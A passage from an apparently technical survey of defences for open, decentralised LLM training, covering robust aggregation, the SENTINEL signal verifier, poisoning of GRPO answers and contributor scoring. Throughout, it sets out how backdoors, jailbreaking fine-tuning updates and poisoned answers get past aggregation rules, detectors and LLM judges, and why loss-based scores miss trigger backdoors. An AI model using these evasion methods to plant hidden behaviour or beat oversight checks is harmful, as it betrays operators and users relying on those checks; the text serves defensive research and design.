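| Hostile members out of 20 | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | No guarantee is possible |

Going from two hostile members to four multiplies the minimum error by less than three in the first column and by six in the second.

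The proof compares two situations. In one, a few honest members have unusual data, and an equal number of hostile members pose as typical ones. In the other, the unusual members are the hostile ones. The server receives the same updates either way, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of the situations. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument for training on random samples, and attributes the unavoidable error to the combination of differing data and hostile members.

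The theorem applies to bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum, and language models' losses are not shaped like this. For more complicated losses, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar bound on how far training stays from a point where the honest gradient is zero. Both are worst-case results, so a particular network may do better.

Their experiment suggests that the lower breaking point matters in practice. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest members, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine hostile members. They tried the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a fourth rule, the geometric median. Every rule failed once hostile members made up more than a quarter of the total, so four hostile members were enough to defeat any of the rules, even with ten honest ones.

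All four rules in that test ran after nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. The step matters most for Krum. A rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest members' spread. The best possible value is $f/(n-2f)$ for $f$ hostile members out of $n$, or 0.125 for two out of 20. For an adapted version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a coefficient of $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, or 6.75 in the same network. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for training requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, so with this coefficient it covers Krum only if $B^2$ is below about 0.15, meaning that members' data are nearly alike. Mixing reduces the coefficient to the best possible order of magnitude.

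A network can also reduce the disagreement between honest updates. If it assigns every contributor a random portion of the same text, as Lidin and colleagues' network does, those updates differ mostly by noise, which is easier to control. The disagreement grows again if contributors add text of their own choosing or train separately for a long time between exchanges, which lets their copies of the model drift apart.

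When members disagree, a rule that discards extreme values also discards the contributions of honest members with rare data, possibly in every round. The error formula does not capture this loss. For example, if only one member has text in a minority language, the network may end up with a model that is protected from outliers but never learns that language.

### Harmful updates that look ordinary

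All of these rules treat an update as suspicious if it is large or far from the others. This worked against the early attacks on federated learning. For instance, an attacker who taught an image classifier to label cats as dogs pulled the parameters in the opposite direction from the honest members, who were teaching it to label cats correctly.

Comparing members' updates does not reliably expose hostile members when the shared model is a language model, according to *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025). In the study, members fine-tune a shared model to follow instructions. Honest members train it to answer ordinary questions helpfully and in detail, while hostile members train it to answer dangerous questions in the same way. Both groups reinforce direct, detailed answers without refusals, so their updates look much alike. The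 attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much as 70%, and six established defences recovered at most four percentage points. Ye and colleagues name the median and Krum among the methods that cannot reliably detect the attack.

Krum did much better in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), where four members trained a shared model of engine wear. A planted backdoor worked 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The backdoor made the hostile update stand out, so Krum consistently rejected it. Krum's results were less consistent against attacks that aimed only to make the model worse, because it uses only one member's update, and the results depended on which member's it selected.

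The engine study also illustrates the limits of defending a small network. With four members, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, because trimming one value from each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. When two of the four members were hostile, both rules did exactly as badly as plain averaging. Krum's success against the backdoor is encouraging, but the original proof does not cover it, because its condition, $n > 2f+2$, requires at least five members to tolerate one hostile member.

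An attacker who knows the rule is harder to stop. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested several rules against attackers who adapted to them. A single attacker defeated norm limits at every workable threshold. Median-of-means, which divides the updates into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, withstood one hostile member in 20 but failed against two. The attackers changed each parameter only slightly, but the changes added up across the model.

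Some networks test the behaviour of each member's model instead of comparing updates. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined two such defences in training where participants at distant sites keep their data and exchange only updates. One discards updates that lower the model's performance on useful tasks. The other sends harmful requests to each uploaded model and checks for harmful answers. Together they stopped simple attempts to remove a model's safety training.

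The defences did not stop a backdoor that Tang and colleagues tested, in which a single hostile participant trained its copy of the model to perform well on the tasks and refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. Across three widely used safety-aligned models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, the attack succeeded 80% of the time and the defences detected it 7% of the time. An earlier version of the work reported over 70% success and under 5% detection for LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 with a few attackers.

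The low detection rate is more worrying than the 80% success rate. That success rate may not carry over to a network with hundreds of members, because each participant has less weight in a plain average as the network grows. But adding members does not make a hidden trigger easier for a test to find.

Newer defences look for subtler signs. An update to a language model may contain billions of numbers, and honest updates vary a great deal, so *FedLNS* (2026) examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model. The server compares the changes in those layers with a reference built from the latest updates of members it has seen before. In an open network, someone with many identities could supply a large share of those updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, 2026) instead uses a classifier to identify malicious contributions, and reports that the classifier remains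 effective even when a high proportion of members are malicious. Such a classifier is most dependable against attacks that resemble its training examples.

The alternative is to accept that some bad updates will get through and repair the model afterwards. In Ye and colleagues' version, the server has a language model write harmful questions with safe answers and ordinary questions with helpful answers, then fine-tunes the combined model on these examples for a few steps. This improved safety by up to 69 percentage points, and the repaired model matched or surpassed one trained without hostile members.

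An earlier study, *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), found that safety training after the attack brought the attack's success rate below 10% but made the model significantly less accurate at its intended task. Ye and colleagues reported no significant loss of helpfulness, perhaps because their repair data included ordinary questions, or because general helpfulness is a less demanding measure than accuracy at one task. Repair also works best against behaviour the defender can trigger, so a backdoor may survive it, as in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*.

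### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on how similar the members' data are and how many hostile members the network must withstand.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Members are trusted, but machines may malfunction | Norm limit, then average | A single hostile member can defeat it |
| Members draw on the same data, and the operator can estimate the number of hostile ones | Trimmed mean | Fails if the estimate is too low |
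| Members draw on the same data, and no estimate is possible | Median | Discards more honest information |
| Attacks are likely to produce conspicuous updates, and members are few but enough for the proof | Krum or Multi-Krum | Results vary between runs, especially with plain Krum |
| Members' data differ, and hostile members are well below a quarter | Nearest-neighbour mixing, then trimmed mean | Requires comparing every pair of updates |
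| Members' data differ, and hostile members may exceed a quarter | Control who can join | The network is less open |

Whoever estimates the number of hostile members has to count identities, not people. If a round combines 15 updates, as in Lidin and colleagues' network, trimming the three highest and three lowest values withstands three hostile identities. The median withstands seven, and Krum's original proof covers six.

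Compression can also make the median unusable for combining updates. When contributors save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of their updates, more than half of them send nothing for most parameters, so the median for those parameters is zero and the model barely learns. The operator has to either take the median of uncompressed updates, which means moving much more data, or choose a method that compares whole updates.

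A norm limit is worth adding to the other rules because it takes little computation and catches gross faults. Before launch, an operator should also simulate hostile members on the network's own data, including members who know the rule in use, because a rule that stops crude attacks may fail against an attack designed to evade it.

An operator concerned about backdoors or unsafe answers should assume that some harmful updates will get past screening, and set aside resources to test and repair the combined model. Someone must then have the authority to change the shared model outside the normal rounds. In a network without a central server, the other members have to trust that party to use this power well.

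## Protecting training that exchanges layer signals or written answers

Robust aggregation compares several members' changes to the same parameters, so it can't check the activations that pass between members who hold different layers. It also works badly when members exchange written answers, because two good answers to the same question may share few words.

### One corrupted signal in a chain of stages

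Robust aggregation can protect the step in which the workers of one stage average their parameters, but not the signals that pass between stages. Suppose eight workers serve the second stage of a model. Each processes a different piece of text, and the next worker needs the activations for that piece. Averaging the eight workers' activations would produce numbers that describe none of the texts. Taking the median or using Krum would fail for the same reason.

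Corrupted activations distort the output of every later stage, so the last stage calculates a misleading loss. The correction signal based on that loss then passes back through the stages and makes even an honest worker in the first stage adjust its parameters wrongly. A worker can also corrupt the correction signal itself, which affects only the stages before it.

Hostile workers can ruin a model by tampering with either activations or correction signals. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, a model that reached a loss of 3.82 without an attack ended at 11.76 when hostile workers sent zeros instead of activations. Sending zeros instead of correction signals raised the loss only to 3.94, but several other false correction signals raised it above 10.

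Lu and colleagues proposed having a second worker repeat every computation. This catches every discrepancy, but it uses half the machines only for checking. Checking a random sample takes less work, but some attacks ruin the model within a few steps, before the checks are likely to catch them.

### How SENTINEL checks the signals

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research built SENTINEL, a detector that avoids repeating the work. The operator places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages, and every signal passes through one. In a network like Agora, the trainers already forward all signals, so the operator can add the check to them. Verifiers hold no layers and need no graphics card. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that renting a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with over a dollar for a worker for a 4-billion-parameter model.

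Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations from its stage. If $h_{t,r}$ is the list that worker $r$ sends at step $t$, and the stage has $d$ workers, the average is

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r}$$

In the tests, $\beta$ was 0.9 for activations, so the newest step makes up a tenth of the average and its influence halves about every seven steps. A second running average tracks the correction signals. Activations differ from text to text, but their typical sizes and signs change slowly during healthy training, so the average is a useful reference.

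When a worker submits a new list, the verifier measures its distance from the running average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between matching entries;
- the squared difference after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread;
- the share of entries whose signs disagree;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distributions of values.

The verifier then has to decide which distances are abnormal. It keeps a record of recent distances that it accepted and finds their quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the values that divide the sorted record into four equal parts. It flags a worker whose distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

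$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

for any of the four measures. For example, with quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and the conventional $k = 1.5$, it accepts distances between 0.55 and 1.45. The verifier keeps adjusting $k$ to hold false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 1%, so the limits move as training progresses.

Each time the verifier flags a worker, it adds one violation to the worker's count, and it bans the worker at five. It removes a violation after 100 clean steps in a row, so an honest machine can recover from an occasional fault. It bans a worker at once for a deviation 100 times above the threshold. If more than half of a stage's remaining workers deviate at the same step, the verifier attributes this to a change in the data and clears them all.

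Honest workers further along the chain also need protection, since a corrupted signal makes their output look suspicious. The verifier that flags a worker therefore notifies the later verifiers, which leave the affected batch out of their statistics and don't count violations for it. When correction signals are sent back along the chain, the verifiers replace the batch's signal with the running average of earlier ones. Workers keep receiving plausible numbers, so they can't tell from the traffic that a verifier has flagged anyone.

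### What the tests caught and missed

Dolatabadi and colleagues report precision, the share of banned workers who really were hostile, and recall, the share of hostile workers who were banned. They combine the two into a score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The main test trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two workers in each stage were hostile, though only a quarter of the hostile workers attacked at the same time. F1 exceeded 90% for 16 of the 24 attacks, and the verifiers usually banned the attackers within about seven steps.

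The detector completely missed four attacks on the correction signal, in which workers reversed the signal or flipped the signs of some of its entries. These attacks raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, which corresponds to an 8% to 19% increase in perplexity. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider such damage limited. It is small compared with a ruined model, but an operator who has paid for months of computing may still find a 19% increase significant.

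Under their convergence theorem, training still settles near a solution if hostile workers keep their deviations below a fixed detection threshold, and the remaining error is proportional to that threshold. A lower threshold limits the damage more tightly but produces more false alarms.

Detection was less consistent in harder tests:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed attacks, 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers | 82–92% | 87–92% | 87–90% |
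| Noise added to activations, 0.6 billion parameters, 256 workers | 100% | 26% | 41% |
| Old activations sent again, 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | 38% | 100% | 55% |
| Noise added to activations, 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | 95% | 69% | 80% |

The 4-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 3.71, close to the 3.67 it reached without an attack, although nearly a third of the hostile workers escaped a ban. When workers of the 1.2-billion-parameter model sent old activations, five of every eight banned workers were honest. That model still trained successfully, but a network that confiscates banned workers' deposits would have punished many honest workers.

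The mixed attacks also help to explain why the design uses four distance measures. The best F1 was 79% with only one measure and 88% with all four. When the verifiers dropped the running average and compared activations only with the average for the current step, 77% of the workers they banned were honest, and the loss rose to 6.2.

### What the operator has to provide

SENTINEL depends on machines that outsiders do not control. The operator must run the verifiers and ensure that the first and last stages are honest, because those stages handle the text and compute the loss. Only honest workers may take part in the warm-up, which sets the verifiers' baseline for normal signals. In the main test, the warm-up took 1,000 of 5,000 steps.

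Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that operators usually stabilise a model in-house anyway before admitting volunteers. In their example, an operator trains a 40-layer model on 40 of its own workers, then admits 280 volunteer workers. The operator still needs one reliable worker per stage in case volunteers leave, but its 40 workers are only 12.5% of the total.

The assumption that fewer than half of the workers in each stage are hostile is harder to guarantee. The tests spread hostile workers evenly across the stages, but random assignment produces clusters. If 128 workers, 32 of them hostile, are randomly assigned to 16 stages of eight, the chance that at least one stage has four or more hostile workers, and so lacks an honest majority, is about 84%. With 16 hostile workers, it is still about 13%.

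Larger stages reduce this risk. For $p$ stages of $d$ workers, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the number $b$ of hostile workers satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

With 16 stages of 100 workers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula allows 528 hostile workers out of 1,600. With only eight workers per stage, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. An operator should therefore put many workers in each stage and keep attackers from choosing their own stage. If a hostile majority in one stage attacked all at once, the verifier would misclassify the attack as a change in the data and clear everyone.

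### A backdoor that leaves the signals nearly normal

All the attacks in these tests were meant to disrupt training. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* instead wanted the model to train normally except for one hidden behaviour. The researchers divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and introduced the backdoor gradually.

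When an unsafe request contained the trigger, the finished model gave an unsafe answer 94% of the time. The figure was about 20% after the same fine-tuning without an attacker, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The attack hardly affected the validation loss, which is measured on text held back from training. A cruder version that planted the whole backdoor at the start caused a visible jump in the loss, and later safety training erased the backdoor. The gradually planted backdoor often still worked after safety training.

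In its summary of its study *Backdoor in the Middle*, Gensyn concludes that learning-based verification "may not provide any security". That goes beyond the evidence, since the researchers measured stealth only by the loss and did not run SENTINEL or any other detector. Whether SENTINEL would catch this attack remains untested.

The verifier would probably struggle to detect the backdoor, because the network's training text did not contain the trigger and the verifier would never have seen the activations that the trigger produces. A slow change in a stage's ordinary output also becomes part of the running average. Each stage in the backdoor experiment had only one worker, so the average for the attacker's stage would have come entirely from the attacker.

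A stage with eight workers would be harder to attack. One altered copy might stand out from the other seven, and averaging the workers' parameters would dilute the change, or a robust rule could reject it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew the detector, tracked its running average and steered their signals steadily towards a target, and it caught all of them. But those attackers caused severe disruption when unchecked, so the result is little evidence that SENTINEL would catch a backdoor that barely changes ordinary output. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that their method does not address.

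A different defence relies on honest training to gradually remove a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) considers an owner who hands the whole model to one randomly chosen trainer at a time, checks a small share of the steps and penalises trainers caught cheating. In the experiments, checking 10% of the steps greatly weakened backdoors without making the model less useful.

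In theory, the strength of this defence depends on how quickly honest training erases a half-planted backdoor. Suppose a quarter of the trainers are hostile and a backdoor takes 20 hostile steps to plant. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, the attack takes 80 steps on average. If a single honest step erases that progress, the attacker needs 20 hostile steps in a row, which would take more than a trillion steps on average. An owner therefore has to measure how quickly the progress is erased before relying on this defence.

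Seddik and colleagues also assume that the checker is reliable and that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew the final step could plant the backdoor just before it, leaving no time for honest training to remove it. The method has not been shown to work for a model divided into stages, where one worker may hold the same layers throughout. An operator could rotate workers between stages to give honest ones a turn at every layer, but moving layers between machines takes time and bandwidth.

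For now, an operator who splits a model into stages should use a detector to catch disruption, apply robust aggregation within each stage, and separately test the finished model for backdoors.

### Why a correct answer can teach bad habits

Reinforcement learning avoids the exchange of activations and updates, because contributors can send ordinary text. Many networks use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the network collects a group of answers and gives each one a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the format and final result are correct and 0 otherwise. It then scores each answer relative to its group:

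$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In a group of 12 answers, the scores depend on how many are correct:

| Correct answers out of 12 | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.6 | −1.7 |

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A rare correct answer has a strong effect, which helps a weak model improve quickly.

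The score applies to every token of an answer, so training also reinforces unwanted text in a correct answer. Some systems also reward intermediate steps, but they check for particular features of a step and do not assess every word. Blagoev and colleagues therefore expect those systems to have the same weakness.

### Four attacks that passed the reward check

The main experiments by Blagoev and colleagues used four 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them hostile. Each round had 32 questions, with 12 answers to each. Three of the attacks used school mathematics problems, and the fourth used problems that the models had to solve by writing programs.

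| Content of the hostile answers | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | The phrase appeared in nearly all answers |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | The error appeared in about 90% of relevant answers |
| A software library chosen by the attacker | Over half of the programs used it |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Answers became more than twice as long |

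The false arithmetic earned full reward because the attacker's answers still ended with the correct result. Honest models then used the wrong sum in their own work, and their accuracy fell sharply on new questions that required that addition. The long answers were also correct, but they make a model more expensive to run because users and operators pay for every extra token.

Most attacks took longer to succeed against 3-billion-parameter models because the honest models produced more correct answers of their own, which lowered the relative score of the hostile answers. The library attack worked about as well as before, and the models' answers grew even longer.

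The strength of an attack also depends on how the network distributes questions. If each member answers different questions, an attacker writes every answer to its own questions, with no honest answers to compete against. In this setup, the false-arithmetic attack lost little strength as the attacker's share fell. When all members answered every question, the planted-phrase attack failed at very low shares. Assigning each question to several members is therefore a useful precaution, although the long answers did more damage when members answered the same questions.

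Other simple precautions did little. Withholding the correct results from contributors did not help, because attackers could generate several answers and take the most common result as correct. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour gave minimal protection and slowed useful learning. Blagoev and colleagues also advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because early in training a correct answer may be the unusual one, and the model needs it to improve.

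### Two ways to filter the answers

If all members have the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have written an incoming answer. The member runs the answer through its copy once and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 that the model considers most likely at that point. (INTELLECT-2 uses a more exact check for a similar purpose, with fingerprints called TOPLOC that help to show which model generated an answer.)

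This likelihood check stopped the planted phrase and the software library. It did not stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". The check cannot work in networks whose members have different models, since an answer that is unlikely for one model may be likely for another.

The alternative is to have a separate language model judge each answer and to withhold the reward from any it classifies as malicious. Blagoev and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote out its criticisms before giving a verdict. This judge stopped the planted phrase and the library completely. The false arithmetic spread until about the 50th round, then the honest models gradually unlearned it.

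To compare judges, the researchers gave them two kinds of hostile answers, 100 of each, and good solutions from the dataset. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that a quarter of all submitted answers contain the planted phrase.

| Judge | Accepts false arithmetic | Accepts planted phrase | Accepts good answers | Planted phrase among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
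| 14 billion parameters, criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% | 1.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% | 23% |
| 7 billion parameters, criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83% | 13% |
| 32 billion parameters, criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% | 11% |

The most effective judge also rejected a quarter of the good answers, so honest members would lose much of their work. The largest judge was better at recognising good answers but often accepted answers containing the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and overlook material outside it. An operator should therefore test a judge on several kinds of unwanted content before using it, rather than choose the largest model.

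Even a judge with a low error rate can let a model learn unwanted behaviour early in training. If the judge accepts one hostile answer and the other 11 in the group get no reward, the hostile answer gets a score of 3.3. This may be why the false arithmetic spread at first, although the judge accepted only 1.5% of such answers in the separate test.

Using the model being trained as its own judge failed. At first the model wrote mostly gibberish and rarely gave a verdict. Later it accepted everything, because training rewarded it only for solving problems, not for recognising bad answers.

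None of the four attacks was designed to get past these filters. Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker might add text that makes the judge approve an answer, but they leave such attacks to future work. Their results therefore show that filtering stops some attacks that don't try to evade it, but not that it would stop an attacker who knows which judge the network uses.

### Why the long answers got through

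Neither filter stopped the needlessly long answers. The attacker had the trained model generate many answers to each question and submitted the longest correct one. Every token was plausible because the model had produced it, and a judge looking for errors or irrelevant material found little to reject. Some hard problems need long reasoning, so length alone doesn't show that an answer is hostile.

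Blagoev and colleagues recommend a maximum answer length for each type of task. This limits the damage from an attack but cuts off honest answers to unusually difficult questions. An operator could base the limit on the lengths of correct answers produced on its own machines, and raise it only for questions that need more space.

A stricter approach would stop contributors from choosing among possible answers. The network could assign each answer a seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. If every machine ran the same model and reproduced its calculations exactly, another member could repeat the work and reject any answer that differed. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a perfect defence under those conditions, but they did not implement it. It also would not work in networks that let members use different models.

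Even a perfect check of the answers would leave the questions unprotected. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training set, without changing the program that assigns rewards. The backdoor worked in models of various sizes and did not reduce their performance on ordinary tasks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned human preference labels when a trusted operator runs the training, because GRPO doesn't use such labels, but this doesn't protect it from poisoned questions. A network that accepts questions from strangers therefore has to screen them as carefully as the answers, or let only the operator supply them.

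## Scoring and paying contributors

A network that pays its contributors needs a rule for scoring the value of each contribution. Contributors then adjust their work to earn the most under that rule, so the rule affects the model as well as the payments.

The main large-scale trial of such a rule was the training of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens and described it in March 2026. They expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20.

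The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so this is a modest standard, but the payments attracted enough useful work to reach it, and no contributor ruined the model.

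### How Gauntlet scores an update

The network scored contributors with Gauntlet, which combines fast checks with slower loss tests. Lidin and colleagues had used it in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The fast checks now covered every contributor.

In the earlier run, the validator checked whether a contributor's copy of the model was outdated by comparing two values from each block of parameters with its own. Each round moved a parameter up or down by one fixed step, so the validator estimated how many rounds apart the copies were by dividing the average difference by the step size. It allowed a gap of up to three rounds. Each failed check multiplied one part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part to about 24% of its original value.

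The slower test scores an update by how far it lowers the loss on randomly chosen text $D$:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the current parameters, $\Delta$ the update and $\beta$ a step smaller than the one used in training. The step is smaller because a single update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step can make even an honest contributor's update look harmful.

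Loss scores from different rounds are hard to compare because a contributor who works the same way every time can score very differently in two consecutive rounds, and the validator tests different contributors each time. Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking within a round was more dependable, so the validator ranks the contributors it has just tested and updates a lasting rating for each. It does this with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for games with many players. Like a chess rating, each contributor's rating changes gradually as results accumulate.

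To tell whether a contributor trained on its assigned text, the validator keeps a running average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\left(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. If a contributor's updates score +1 with probability $p$, then $\mu$ settles around $2p-1$. A contributor who trains on the assigned text and scores +1 in 80% of comparisons ends up with $\mu$ near 0.6. One who copies another contributor's updates ends up near zero, because a copied update suits the assigned text no better than any other text and so scores +1 about half the time.

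The final score is $\mu$ multiplied by the rating, so a contributor with a high rating still scores low without signs of training on the assigned text. To set the payments in the earlier run, the validator subtracted the lowest score from every score and squared the results. For example, scores of 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 16 and 64, so the three contributors receive 0%, 20% and 80% of the money.

In the Covenant-72B run, the network also scaled the chosen updates by their median length before averaging them. If most updates have a length of about 1 and one has a length of 50, scaling brings the large one down to about 1, so it makes up roughly 6% of the average of 17 updates.

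| Check | Bad members it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast checks | Faulty machines, contributors who send nothing | A harmful update in the right format |
| Loss on random text | Saboteurs | Damage that the sampled text does not bring out |
| Assigned against random text | Lazy contributors who copy an update | Harmful training added to the assigned work |
| Rating over many rounds | Contributors who did well once by luck | A contributor with a good record who turns hostile |
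| Scaling by median length | Anyone who sends an oversized update | A harmful update of ordinary size |

There is little evidence that these checks work against deliberate attacks. Lidin and colleagues report no test with hostile contributors in the main text on Covenant-72B. The simulations in their earlier paper had three contributors: an ordinary one, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings separated them correctly. The paper also mentions that giving all updates the same length greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine contributors, but gives no figures.

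The 72-billion-parameter network left out an average of seven or eight active contributors per round. Some had failed a check or sent a poor update, but others may have been left out only because of the 20-contributor limit. The number therefore doesn't show how many attacks the checks stopped, or whether there were any.

Testing only a few contributors at a time also leaves gaps between tests of each one. If a validator tested five of 24 contributors per round, as many as in the earlier run, it would reach each of them about once in five rounds, or every hour and three-quarters at the pace of the Covenant-72B run. Between tests, a contributor with a high rating could keep its place as long as it passed the fast checks.

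### Why a backdoor can earn a good score

Suppose a hostile contributor's update has two parts, $h$ from honest training and $b$ from planting a backdoor. For a small step, the loss score is approximately

$$\text{LossScore} \approx \beta\,\nabla L(\theta, D)\cdot h \;+\; \beta\,\nabla L(\theta, D)\cdot b$$

where $\nabla L(\theta, D)$ is the direction in which the loss on the sampled text rises fastest. The term with $h$ is the benefit of the honest work. The term with $b$ is whatever side effect the backdoor has on the sampled text. If the trigger does not appear in the sample, this side effect can be close to zero, however much $b$ changes the model's response to the trigger. The validator measures only the sum, which the honest work can make large.

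A bigger sample helps little if the trigger is rare. Suppose one passage in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that passage by 10, which is a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, and the validator would have to detect this among scores that vary widely from round to round even for honest contributors. If the trigger never occurs in the dataset, no sample of the dataset can reveal the backdoor.

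The other checks have the same limitation, because someone planting a backdoor can also train on the assigned text and keep an up-to-date copy of the model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a hidden backdoor similarly passed tests of both usefulness and safety, although they studied a different kind of network.

A backdoor that escapes notice must still survive being combined with about 16 other updates. It must also survive compression, since each contributor to Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Updates from honest contributors may do little to remove the backdoor, because those contributors train on text without the trigger. It is an open question whether one contributor could plant a lasting backdoor in a model this large under these conditions.

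Operators therefore have to search for backdoors separately from the scoring, on saved copies of the model. Cloud storage records a reliable upload time for each update, so an operator that keeps the updates can look up who contributed in the rounds when an unwanted behaviour first appeared.

### Contributors who work for the score

The loss score rewards immediate improvement, but the operator wants a good model at the end. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the open network led the centrally controlled comparison early on but did not end with a better model. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, and the open network's model was half a point worse on a second test and 0.3 points better on a third. Nobody controlled how much text the contributors processed, so the comparison doesn't show why.

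Gauntlet's comparison between assigned and random text limits this kind of gaming well because it records only which score was higher. Contributors who train excessively on the assigned text gain little once they reliably win the comparison, and they may lose rating points if their updates become worse on other text. This works only if contributors cannot predict the random text and train on it too.

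Contributors can also try to game the scoring system by dividing their processors among several identities. The squared payments are meant to discourage this, but they do so only if scores rise fast enough with computing power. Suppose a contributor with $m$ processors scores $m^a$ points above the lowest contributor. A single identity then earns in proportion to $m^{2a}$, while $m$ identities with one processor each earn $m$ in total, so the single identity earns more only if $a$ is greater than one half. With ten processors, a single identity earns ten times as much as ten separate ones if $a = 1$, the same if $a = 0.5$, and only 40% as much if $a = 0.3$.

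Each addition of text usually improves an update less than the last, so an operator should measure the exponent of this relationship on its own network. Doubling the text raised the rating in the simulation, but this result does not show how long the gains continue.

For Covenant-72B, the hardware requirement was probably a stronger barrier. Controlling a majority of an average round would take nine identities, or 72 B200 processors if each identity did its own training. Gauntlet cannot confirm that each one did, because a single machine could serve several identities and still produce updates that reflect the assigned text. Operators should therefore also look for unusually similar updates.

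### Who checks the validators

A dishonest validator could give high scores to its friends, or to contributors it runs itself. Bittensor therefore combines the scores of several validators. Bittensor's blockchain hosts many subnets, which are separate markets for particular kinds of AI work, each with its own owner, contributors and validators. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that the owner received 18% of a subnet's rewards, the contributors shared 41%, and the validators shared the other 41%.

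Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* documents the combining rule. Each validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it. For each contributor $j$, the network finds the highest score that enough stake supports:

$$c_j = \max\Big\{\, w : \sum_{i:\; w_{ij} \ge w} s_i \;\ge\; \kappa \Big\}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the score that validator $i$ gives contributor $j$, $s_i$ is the validator's share of the stake, and $\kappa$ is normally 0.5. The network lowers every score above $c_j$ to $c_j$, then averages each contributor's scores, weighted by stake. It pays contributors in proportion to these averages.

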